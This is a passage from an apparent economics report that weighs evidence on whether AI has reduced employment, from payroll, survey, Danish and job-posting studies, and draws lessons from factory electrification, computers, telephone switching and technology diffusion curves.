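That three-year rise is not clear evidence of an AI effect either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment also rose among young workers without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI, and concludes that AI probably isn't behind the weak job market. This is some evidence against an AI effect, but graduates who can't find professional work may take jobs from people without degrees, which would spread any harm from AI to both groups.

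The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, takes a broader approach by tracking how the mix of occupations changes. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most at risk should employ fewer people. Their first analysis found a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

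The occupational mix can reveal large upheavals but is insensitive to small ones. Customer service representatives make up about 2 percent of American workers. If a tenth of them moved to other occupations, only 0.2 percent of the workforce would have moved, which could easily go unnoticed amid ordinary job changes. The mix also stays the same if firms hire fewer junior developers and more senior ones, although payroll records suggest that the change is in the balance between junior and senior developers.

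### Why payroll and household findings differ

The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different outcomes. A graduate who fails to get a job as a programmer and works in a shop instead does not appear in an exposed occupation in the payroll data, but the CPS counts them as employed. Another graduate may return to university and leave the labour force. Someone who has never had a job has no previous occupation on record, so Anthropic cannot place them in either the exposed or the unexposed group when it compares unemployment rates.

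Fairlie and Wu avoid this last problem because they select people by education. But their group includes graduates heading for every kind of work, which dilutes any effect on the exposed occupations. Graduate unemployment could therefore change little despite a large shortfall in some entry-level jobs, as long as most of the people affected find something else to do.

The results also depend on which firms are studied. ADP's clients in the study are larger than average, have all survived since at least 2021, and have a larger share of their workers in exposed occupations than the economy as a whole. Young people may have found exposed jobs at start-ups or other employers outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a national survey by the US Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed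 occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in the national survey. The confidence interval for the national figure runs from −5.5 to +1.1 points, so sampling error in the survey alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The two sources disagree only in certain industries. In professional, information and financial services they nearly match, with gaps of 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, the payroll data show a gap of 7.4 points, while in the survey the most exposed occupations grew faster by 24.5 points. Some of the disagreement comes from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which altered the weight it gives each respondent. Without weights, the survey's national gap roughly doubles to 4.7 points.

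The decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs is credible for white-collar industries because two independent sources agree on it there. The 19 percent figure is not a good estimate for the whole country.

### Linking adoption to pay and hours in Denmark

The American studies described so far don't record whether individual workers used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations about their AI use and linked the answers to monthly government records, which include pay, up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive.

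The researchers compared how earnings and hours changed for adopters and others before and after chatbots arrived. They found no effect on either, for individual workers or workplaces, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported the same result for intensive users, early adopters, workplaces that had invested heavily and early-career jobs. Adoption was associated with changes in tasks and moves between occupations.

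This is the strongest null result because it measures adoption directly and rules out even quite small effects. The worker-level evidence misses people whom a firm never hired, since they cannot be among its AI users. Comparing workplaces helps fill this gap because a workplace that stops replacing people who leave will usually record fewer hours.

The study's main limitation is that its records end before agents came into wide use, so it tests the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. People who use a chatbot also don't necessarily give it much of their work. If adopters handed over only a few percent of their tasks, an effect on hours above 2 percent was unlikely, whatever the chatbots could do.

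### Job postings and AI agents

Job advertisements respond sooner than employment because employers decide to recruit before they hire. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) combines 34.8 million US job advertisements from 1,784 publicly listed companies with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 percent of global AI use. The records show when a model ended its reply by calling an outside software tool, which the researchers treat as a sign of agent use. The share of such use, measured by text processed, rose from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later.

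OpenRouter doesn't show which listed companies use agents, so the researchers inferred each company's exposure from its share price. For each 26-week period, they estimated how strongly a company's weekly stock return moved with the growth of agent use on OpenRouter, after adjusting for market-wide movements. A company gets a high score if its shares tend to rise in weeks when agent use grows rapidly.

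For each standard deviation increase in this measure, a company's job postings grew 2.11 percent less in the following six months and 3.20 percent less in the following nine. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant relationship with postings once the researchers accounted for agents. The standard error of the six-month estimate is about 0.7 points, so the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is about 2 percent, slightly smaller than the one it found.

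The measure works only if investors have a reasonable idea of which companies agents will affect, growth on one platform reflects the use of agents elsewhere, and nothing else that moves share prices in the same weeks also drives later recruitment. Individual scores are noisy because each estimate covers only 26 weeks. Random noise would normally make the relationship between scores and recruitment look weaker than it is, but a shared cause, such as news about particular companies' prospects, could produce a relationship even if agents had no effect.

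Borri and colleagues checked the scores against what companies told investors. In an average six-month period, 5.5 percent of companies mentioned AI agents in the main business sections of their filings. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with an increase of about 1.4 percentage points in that share. The scores therefore contain some information about agents, but a mention in a filing is weak evidence that agents do much of the company's work.

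The researchers also studied the 29 September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, a tool for delegating programming work to AI agents. They fixed each company's score just before the release and compared postings afterwards. Companies with scores one standard deviation higher had 4.73 percent lower posting growth over six months. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs, while the estimate for senior jobs was close to zero. An estimate that also accounts for general AI exposure amounts to about 82 fewer postings at a company with the average number, 2,006.

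Reading this as an effect of the release requires assuming that high- and low-scoring companies would otherwise have had similar trends. The researchers found no significant difference in any month before the release, which supports the assumption. But estimates for a single month are imprecise. The October 2025 estimate has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and if earlier months are similar, the check could reliably detect only differences of about 6 percent or more, which is larger than the effect itself. The estimate across all periods is also largest in the health industry, at 7.5 percent per standard deviation, and health is not an obvious place for agents to have replaced the most workers.

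Even if the effect is real, the loss of jobs so far is smaller than the fall in postings. If a company that replaces a fifth of its staff each year cuts hiring by 4 percent, in line with postings, its workforce will shrink by less than 1 percent in a year. The study also compares companies with each other, so it doesn't show whether total hiring fell. It is still the most relevant evidence on recent AI, because it covers the months when the use of agents grew rapidly.

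### Missing jobs and the trend they are missing from

The largest estimate in the debate comes from a simpler method, projecting past job growth forward. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, which a former US commerce secretary co-founded. It found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. The researchers think the missing workers were never hired, which fits the payroll evidence.

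The estimated number of missing white-collar jobs depends heavily on the projection. The shortfall is about 4.5 percent, built up over roughly seven years since 2019. If annual growth in white-collar employment had fallen about two-thirds of a percentage point below the earlier trend for reasons unrelated to AI, that would account for the whole shortfall. A slower-growing workforce or an end to the long expansion of office work could have reduced growth that much. The method has no comparison group, so the usual calculation of a detectable effect doesn't apply, and the uncertainty lies almost entirely in the choice of trend.

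Recorded white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But April 2023 came soon after a period of very heavy hiring, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of that hiring as possible causes. They also found that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged in the wider economy.

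### What the studies can exclude

The studies differ as much in the AI they cover as in the size of effect they can detect.

| Study | Smallest effect it could reliably detect | AI it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, payrolls | About 10 points of employment growth at ages 22–25, or 15 when accounting for education | Chatbots, with agents in the final year |
| Anthropic, unemployment | About 1 point | Mostly chatbots |
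| Fairlie and Wu, graduate unemployment | Roughly 2 points, on the assumptions above | Models in use by summer 2026 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, earnings and hours | Rules out effects above 2 percent | Chatbots up to the end of 2024 |
| Borri and colleagues, job postings | About 2 percent per standard deviation of exposure | Agents in 2025 and 2026 |

Together, these results rule out a rapid collapse of office employment by mid-2026. In the worked example, the fast forecast implied a loss of 3 percent of all jobs, or 7.5 percent of exposed jobs if all the losses fell there. If even a third of those who lost jobs had become unemployed, the exposed group's unemployment rate would have risen by about 2.5 points, more than twice the smallest increase Anthropic could detect. The payroll data also show employment in the most exposed occupations still growing. None of this contradicts a forecast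 that rapid uptake will begin in 2027.

They cannot exclude the smaller losses that the other two forecasts predict. In the same example, exposed employment fell by 0.75 percent under slow adoption and by 0.15 percent under slow capability. None of the studies of employment or unemployment could reliably distinguish between these two losses, and the Danish limit of 2 percent is above both.

More precise data would still not show why an effect was small. Suppose, as before, that half of the labour AI saves turns into fewer hours. The Danish limit then means that chatbots were doing at most about 4 percent of their users' work. As in the worked example, a 4 percent share could come from capable chatbots that people used lightly (for 8 percent of the half of the work they could do) or from weak ones that people used heavily (for 40 percent of the tenth they could do).

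The gap between young and experienced workers in employment records since 2022 shows which workers are affected as well as how many, but it fits two explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that senior jobs are safe because AI can replace knowledge that people learn from books and courses but not the judgement they gain through years of practice. It is also possible that AI could do much of the senior work, but firms have so far only stopped recruiting, which barely affects people who are already employed. Both explanations predict fewer juniors and steady numbers of senior staff.

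## Historical cases: electric factories, computers and telephone exchanges

People who expect AI to change employment slowly often point to earlier inventions, especially the electric motor, that worked for decades before they had much effect on the economy. Economists call electricity and computers general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy can use them but gets the full benefit only after other changes, such as new buildings, new skills and reorganised work. Automatic telephone exchanges are a narrower case because they took over the main task of a single occupation.

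### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. The engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

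Factory owners probably began to drive machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

During the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A department could now run while the rest of the factory stood idle, and firms could put machines for related work close together.

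The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on each machine and no shafts. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of production and use overhead cranes where the shafts had been. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) adds that factories no longer needed walls strong enough to support the shafts. Firms could build light, single-storey buildings in which materials moved quickly from one machine to the next, and could alter one department without stopping the others.

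Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in US factories in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, just over half in 1919 and about 78 percent in 1929. The gain in productivity came late in this process. David and Wright measure it by total factor productivity, which rises when output grows by more than extra labour and capital can explain. In US manufacturing it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

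Employment data would have been a poor guide to what electric motors could do. According to estimates in Devine's article, hours worked in manufacturing rose by 74 percent between 1899 and 1919, while motors went from a marginal source of power to the main one. Hours fell by about 5 percent in the following decade, which could easily have had other causes. The change was much clearer in output per hour, which rose by 72 percent in that decade as output grew by 64 percent.

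### Why factory owners waited

For a large factory in the early 1890s, steam was cheaper than electricity. Big steam engines were fairly efficient, and the young electric utilities could supply large amounts of power only at a high price, if at all. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that the real price of electricity fell by just 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902. Between 1912 and 1920 it fell by about 10 percent a year, as utilities built larger power stations and linked them in regional networks.

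Even when electricity became competitive, an owner with a working steam engine had little reason to scrap it. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was at best around 0.75 percent of the total. David and Wright consider the cost of replacing plant that still worked the main reason uptake was slow before the 1920s.

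The large gains came from reorganising production, and manufacturers had to discover them. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were probably the more successful cases, since manufacturers chose what to report. In the 1890s most engineers had advised against giving separate motors to any but the largest machines, partly because this unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to replace group drive for nearly all large tools, but some people still defended group drive in 1926. A shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

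That factory would have counted as fully electrified, although it had never reorganised its work around electric power. The same was true of many factories that contributed to the 25 percent figure for 1909. Measured adoption therefore rose well before the changes that raised productivity. Many firms made those changes only when the investment boom of the 1920s gave them a reason to build new plants.

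### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By David's figures, US total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. Economists called this combination of rapid innovation and stagnant productivity the productivity paradox and offered several explanations.

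One explanation was that firms still had too few computers to make much difference. In 1979 computers provided only about 0.6 percent of the services that businesses got from their equipment. The share had reached 13.8 percent by 1990, but equipment is only one of the inputs to production. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that computer hardware and software added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth between 1987 and 1993. The small number of computers explains why they had not raised growth much, but not why productivity growth had collapsed.

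Another explanation was that official statistics missed much of the improvement. If statisticians overestimate inflation, they underestimate real output, and a government commission had found that the US consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year. A constant error could not explain a slowdown, so David tried the extreme assumption that an error of 0.6 to 1.1 points began only in 1966. Even with that correction, productivity growth after 1966 fell short of its earlier rate. The economy's shift towards services, whose output is hard to measure, explained only about 12 percent of the slowdown in output per hour.

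David favoured delay as the explanation. In his 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, he compared computers with electric motors and argued that firms needed decades to develop the skills, equipment and organisation that a general-purpose technology requires. He did not think this ruled out the other explanations, and he also thought personal computers had shortcomings as office tools. Owning one could cost a business ten times its purchase price, and staff spent much of the time it saved learning new software and dealing with problems in it.

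US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s. When David wrote in January 2000, output per hour was growing by about 2 percent a year, and many economists suspected that the upturn was temporary. It proved substantial. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015), in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, cite a breakdown of growth in output per hour between 1995 and 2004. Investment in information and communications technology contributed 0.78 percentage points a year, and greater efficiency in producing that technology contributed 0.72. Other investment added 0.44 points, and efficiency gains in the rest of the economy added 0.90.

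Computers did therefore come to matter for productivity, and anyone who had concluded in 1987 that they never would was wrong. But the upturn is weaker evidence for David's explanation than it seems. More than half of the growth in this breakdown came from buying more of the technology and making it more efficiently, which the "too few computers" explanation also predicts. Gains from reorganised work would mostly appear in the 0.90 points, which also include all improvements unrelated to computers.

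### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can make productivity look worse before it improves. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after a line that dips and then climbs. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) summarise the argument in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, writing that firms have to make intangible investments, which delay the measured gains but lead to a take-off later. These investments include training staff and redesigning work processes.

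The dip comes partly from how national accounts are compiled. David explains that they treat the wages of people who reorganise a business as a cost, but do not count the improved organisation as output. When the new organisation later helps to raise output, they do not count it as an input either. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high afterwards.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. In the third year the ten return to production, and all 100 employees make 1.2 units each. Output is now 120 units, and measured productivity is 20 percent above where it started.

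Part of that gain is a return on the earlier investment, for which the firm gave up 20 units of output. If the investment has to earn 20 percent a year to cover its wear and a normal profit, it accounts for 4 of the 20 extra units, and the true gain in efficiency is 16 percent. The firm employs 100 people throughout, so neither the investment nor the gain would appear in employment data.

The J-curve explains how productivity can be weak while firms adopt a valuable technology, but weak productivity is not evidence that the technology is valuable. A firm that spent two years reorganising around a useless technology would record the same 10 percent drop. David warned that firms in such a transition also put resources into "blind alleys" that they later abandon. Productivity figures from the dip therefore do little to distinguish useful investments from useless ones. Later figures are more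 informative, because only a useful technology produces the rise.

### Telephone operators

Telephone operators used to connect calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross ask why the change took so long when AT&T had plenty of money, skilled engineers and a subsidiary that made its equipment.

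For the first few decades, automatic telephone switches were not good enough. AT&T tested them in the early 1900s and found no real savings and no better service than operators gave. By 1917 the switches could match operators on speed and errors, and AT&T began recommending them for large cities. Its engineers expected the switches to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent.

AT&T also had to change other parts of its business to use the switches. Operators recorded the length of calls for billing, helped callers who had trouble and dealt with emergencies. Replacing them required new telephones, directories and accounting methods, and sometimes new buildings. AT&T also had to teach people to dial. Customers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, so the company put letters on the dial to let them enter the first part of the name.

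Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can hold up automation. A product requires several activities, and one central task, such as connecting calls, is part of all of them. Automating a task saves money, and so does using the same kind of technology for tasks that depend on each other. Suppose an activity costs 1.00 before any savings. Automating the central task saves 0.15, automating the activity's own task saves another 0.15, and having both tasks manual or both automated saves 0.20. The activity then costs 0.80 if both tasks are manual, 0.85 if only the central task is automated, and 0.50 if both are. Automating only the central task raises the running cost, even though automating both would cut it by more than a third, so a firm has to be able to pay for the whole change at once.

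Automatic switching paid off first in large cities, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. By 1940 telephone companies had at least partly automated service in 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study, but in only 7 percent of those outside the top 500.

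Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates on which cities changed to dial service and matched them with census records from 1910 to 1940. Their sample included 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, 261 of which switched before the 1940 census. They compared changes in employment in cities that had switched with changes in those that had not. The switch reduced the number of operators by nearly 50 percent, but total telephone employment fell by about 30 percent, partly because companies hired more clerks and mechanics.

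The number of operators in the US telephone industry rose from roughly 140,000 in 1920 to nearly 190,000 in 1930, although dial service had spread to 32 percent of AT&T's system by then. Demand for calls was growing quickly, and most places still used operators. Someone relying on the national count could have concluded that automatic switches couldn't replace operators, even though the switches were halving the number of operators in one city after another.

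The city comparison was a strong test because most of these cities adopted the switches in a single step on a known date. The share of local calls handled by the switches jumped from zero to nearly all, while it stayed at zero in many similar cities. The fall in jobs still understated what the switches could do with local calls, because operators continued to handle long-distance calls and enquiries.

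The effect was also hard to see in the wider labour market. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that automation did not reduce overall employment among later generations of young women, the group that had supplied most operators, because growth in clerical and service jobs made up for the loss. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

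### How far the comparison holds

Critics of David's comparison said that computers had spread much faster than electric motors, so the history of one was no guide to the other. They were right by the simplest measure. Electricity took 25 years to grow from about 0.5 to 38 percent of the power for driving factory machinery, while computers took about 18 years to make the same rise as a share of equipment services. David replied that it was better to count only the motors that drove machines on the factory floor, because these had most to do with the productivity gains. Their horsepower, relative to all mechanical power in manufacturing, grew by 26.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, almost the same rate as the computer share between 1979 and 1997 (26.4 percent).

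The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen far faster than electricity prices. David answered with Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, more slowly than electricity prices fell between 1912 and 1920. Both of David's close matches between the two technologies depend on the choice of years and measures. He acknowledged that such similarities were probably coincidences and claimed only that critics had dismissed the comparison too quickly. He warned against using the history of electricity to predict when computers would pay off.

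A more serious doubt is whether electricity caused the boom of the 1920s. Bakker and colleagues estimated that it accounted for only 28 percent of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity in that decade. Their figure includes indirect benefits, which they estimated by checking whether productivity growth sped up more in industries that added more motor power. This method would miss any benefit that reached all industries equally, so the true share could be higher. If productivity grew by 5 percent a year, electricity's share would be 1.4 percentage points, still more than the total growth rate of the preceding decades.

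David and Wright name a second cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and kept their workers longer. Economists have had trouble separating these causes because few records of individual factories survive. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which uses state reports on manufacturers in North Carolina, explains that the original returns from the national census of manufacturing no longer exist.

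Evidence from other countries gives the electricity explanation some support. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, found that long-term growth in output per worker sped up in the United States, Britain and Japan broadly as electricity spread. In Japan, growth rose from 0.9 percent a year in 1896–1927 to 3.1 percent in 1927–1938. Germany was an exception, because its growth between the wars was no faster than in its best periods before 1914. After removing the effects of the business cycle, they found that American growth had begun to speed up in about 1906. If so, the gains from electricity arrived more gradually than the contrast between the 1920s and the previous three decades suggests.

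The slow spread of electric motors and automatic telephone exchanges is well documented, but these examples are famous partly because they took so long, so they don't show that most technologies spread slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly where it suited local conditions, and that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century. None of these required users to change much else about how they worked. An average over many technologies is a better starting point for a forecast than a few memorable cases.

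The long delays also include years when the technology could not yet do the job, which are not part of the deployment lag. Automatic switching reached 60 percent of AT&T's system 51 years after Strowger's invention, but 23 years after 1917, when AT&T judged it good enough for large cities. For factories, David dates the main components of a general electricity supply to about 1902 or 1903. Electric motors passed half of factory power roughly 16 years after that, and 36 years after their first use. These starting dates are debatable because quality and cost improved gradually, and small towns waited longer for equipment worth installing.

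History supports the forecast that AI capabilities will improve slowly as well as the forecast that adoption will be slow. In 1905, AT&T knew from testing automatic switches that they still had shortcomings. If AI's remaining weaknesses disappear faster than those of early telephone switches did, the part of the delay caused by technical weaknesses will be shorter.

Other parts may be shorter too, because AI needs less new equipment on the user's side. A factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building to get the full benefit of electricity, whereas an office can use a new AI model through the computers it already has. But AT&T also had to change its billing, get regulators to approve new prices and persuade customers to dial their own calls. A company that wants AI to handle customer complaints faces similar problems, however quickly it can install the software.

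## What diffusion curves can predict

Besides electric motors and telephone switches, economists have measured how dozens of other technologies spread. They usually plot the share of possible users who have adopted a technology against time. This diffusion curve tends to be S-shaped, with adoption starting slowly, speeding up and then leveling off. A forecaster can fit such a curve to the first few years of data on AI adoption and extend it, but the early data are a poor guide to where adoption will level off.

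### The logistic curve and hybrid corn

The most common formula for an S-shaped curve is the logistic:

share of users at time t = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The speed, b, determines how steeply the curve climbs, and a determines when adoption starts. At any moment, the share grows at a yearly rate of b × current share × (1 − current share / K). Growth is slow when there are few users, fastest when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and slow again when few potential users remain.

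Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage that farmers in different parts of the United States planted with hybrid seed. Areas differed in when adoption began, how fast it spread and the share at which it levelled off, and each of these differences had economic causes.

Farmers in parts of Iowa planted 10 percent of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that level only after 1948. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes this gap mainly to the supply of seed. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Across the country, the order in which areas reached 10 percent almost matched the order in which hybrids first clearly outyielded ordinary corn in those areas (a rank correlation of 0.93).

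In 1940, Alabama's farmers were adopting hybrids slowly because there was little seed worth adopting. The state's diffusion curve alone could not have shown whether the cause was the farmers or the seed. The evidence came from yield tests, which measured the seed's performance directly.

Once good seed was available, profit explained much of the difference in how quickly farmers adopted it. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so a farmer getting 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10 bushels, while one getting 20 gained only 3 or 4. Farmers switched faster where yields were higher and where each farm grew more corn. The economist Edwin Mansfield found a similar pattern for industrial innovations such as diesel locomotives, although the size of the initial investment also mattered. Griliches acknowledged that poor land and poor farmers usually went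 together, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from low profits rather than poverty.

Profit affected the ceiling too. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted hybrids on nearly all their corn acreage. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota the share had levelled off at 30 to 60 percent, because hybrids were profitable only on better or irrigated land. Griliches warned that these ceilings would change if breeders produced better hybrids.

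In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a related model in which some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others imitate existing users. The chance that a remaining non-user adopts in a given year is p + q × the share of eventual users who have already adopted, where p measures initiative and q measures imitation. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, the chance is 2 percent at launch and 22 percent once half have adopted. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve.

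An S-shaped curve can result from differences between firms as well as from imitation. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, also describes models in which firms adopt at different times because they differ in size, skills and other characteristics. If a product steadily becomes cheaper or better, more of these firms find it worthwhile, which can produce the same curve. An S-shaped curve for AI would therefore not show whether the remaining non-users are waiting for information, a lower price or a more capable product.

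### How long technologies have taken to reach countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. It found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred adoption dates from how the use of each technology grew. Growth slows most sharply soon after a technology arrives, so a country where growth is slowing faster than in another probably adopted the technology later. In a 2008 version of the study, this method dated the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States and 1901 in Japan. For about three in ten combinations of country and technology, it put adoption implausibly early, more than ten years before the invention, and they discarded those estimates.

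Lags vary so much that the average is a weak starting point for a forecast about AI. In the 2008 version, the mean lag was 47 years, the median 35 and the standard deviation 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation and differences between countries for 18 percent, so a forecaster should give most weight to technologies that resemble AI.

Lags have also become shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags fell by about 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. Fink and colleagues extended the analysis to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found average lags of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

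Part of this decline comes from the limits of the data. 4G networks date from 2009 and the data on them end in 2023, which is too short a period to show a lag of 30 or 40 years. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend among technologies from before 1950, for which there has been much more time to observe late adopters, so much of the decline is probably real.

Adoption lags can't keep falling by 4.3 years per decade. Personal computers, which Comin and Hobijn date to 1973, had a lag of 14 years, so at that rate countries would adopt a 2022 technology seven years before it was invented. Fink and colleagues instead estimate that lags fall by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, which would imply a lag of about eight years for a 2022 technology.

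Some recent technologies had long lags. Fink and colleagues estimate 56 years for solar power, counting from the first silicon solar cell in 1954, and 37 years for electric cars, counting from a 1973 prototype. Solar cells worked in 1954 but for decades cost too much for ordinary electricity supply, so the lag since invention is longer than the deployment lag, as with telephone switches. For AI, the deployment lag starts at a different date for each kind of work.

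### First use and depth of use

Cross-country studies mainly measure how long a technology takes to reach a country. That delay is short for chatbots, because in most countries anyone with an internet connection can use one. Job forecasts differ on how long the later delays within firms will last.

Corn farmers also took time to move from first use to full use. Almost none planted all their land with hybrids the first time, so a farmer could have adopted the seed and still grow mostly ordinary corn. Many AI users are at the same stage. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in the 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, estimate that 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, but that it assisted only 1 to 7 percent of work hours.

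Depth of use is also harder to extrapolate. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once researchers account for how intensively people use them. The share of homes with electricity can't exceed 100 percent, but each home can keep using more electricity for decades. Fink and colleagues estimate that even after adopting technologies, developing economies use them about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

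Even the measured rate of first use depends on what researchers count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys in which US adoption of AI at the end of 2025 was about 18 percent of firms, 41 percent of workers, or 78 percent of firms weighted by employment. Each figure belongs on a different diffusion curve, and none measures how extensively adopters use AI.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

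Suppose two technologies each start with 1 percent of potential users and spread at a speed of 0.8 a year. One will level off at 30 percent and the other at 90 percent.

| Year | Users if the ceiling is 30% | Users if the ceiling is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 13.7% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 8 | 28.6% | 78.4% |

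In year 3 the curves are less than two percentage points apart, although one technology will eventually have three times as many users as the other. A survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.9 points at this level of use, so it could easily miss the difference. By year 5 the gap is nearly 15 points, and any decent survey would show it.

This comparison assumes the forecaster knows the speed of diffusion, which normally has to be estimated too. If the technology with the 90 percent ceiling spreads at 0.73 a year instead of 0.8, its curve stays within about a quarter of a percentage point of the other through year 3. By year 5, however, the two reach 27.2 and 19.6 percent, respectively. The early data therefore fit a high ceiling with slightly slower diffusion about as well as a low ceiling with slightly faster diffusion.

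The ceiling becomes easier to estimate once growth slows, because a logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling. With a speed of 0.8, the curve with the 30 percent ceiling reaches that point after about 4.2 years and the other after 5.6. Real adoption can also slow for temporary reasons, such as a recession or a disappointing product, and a forecaster who mistakes a pause for the halfway point will set the ceiling too low.

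### Generative AI, computers and the internet at the same age

In an earlier version of their paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming counted the years since each technology reached the mass market: August 1981 for personal computers, with the IBM PC; April 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic; and November 2022 for generative AI, with ChatGPT. About 20 percent of people used a PC in its third year, and about 20 percent used the internet in its second. The newest version puts generative AI use at 45 percent after two years.

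By spring 2026 the figure was 62 percent, according to the researchers' quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. AI had taken about three and a half years to reach a level that the internet reached in seven. But AI gained most of that lead in its first two years. Since late summer 2024, AI use has grown by about 10 percentage points a year, not much faster than internet use, which grew by 8 points a year between its second and seventh years.

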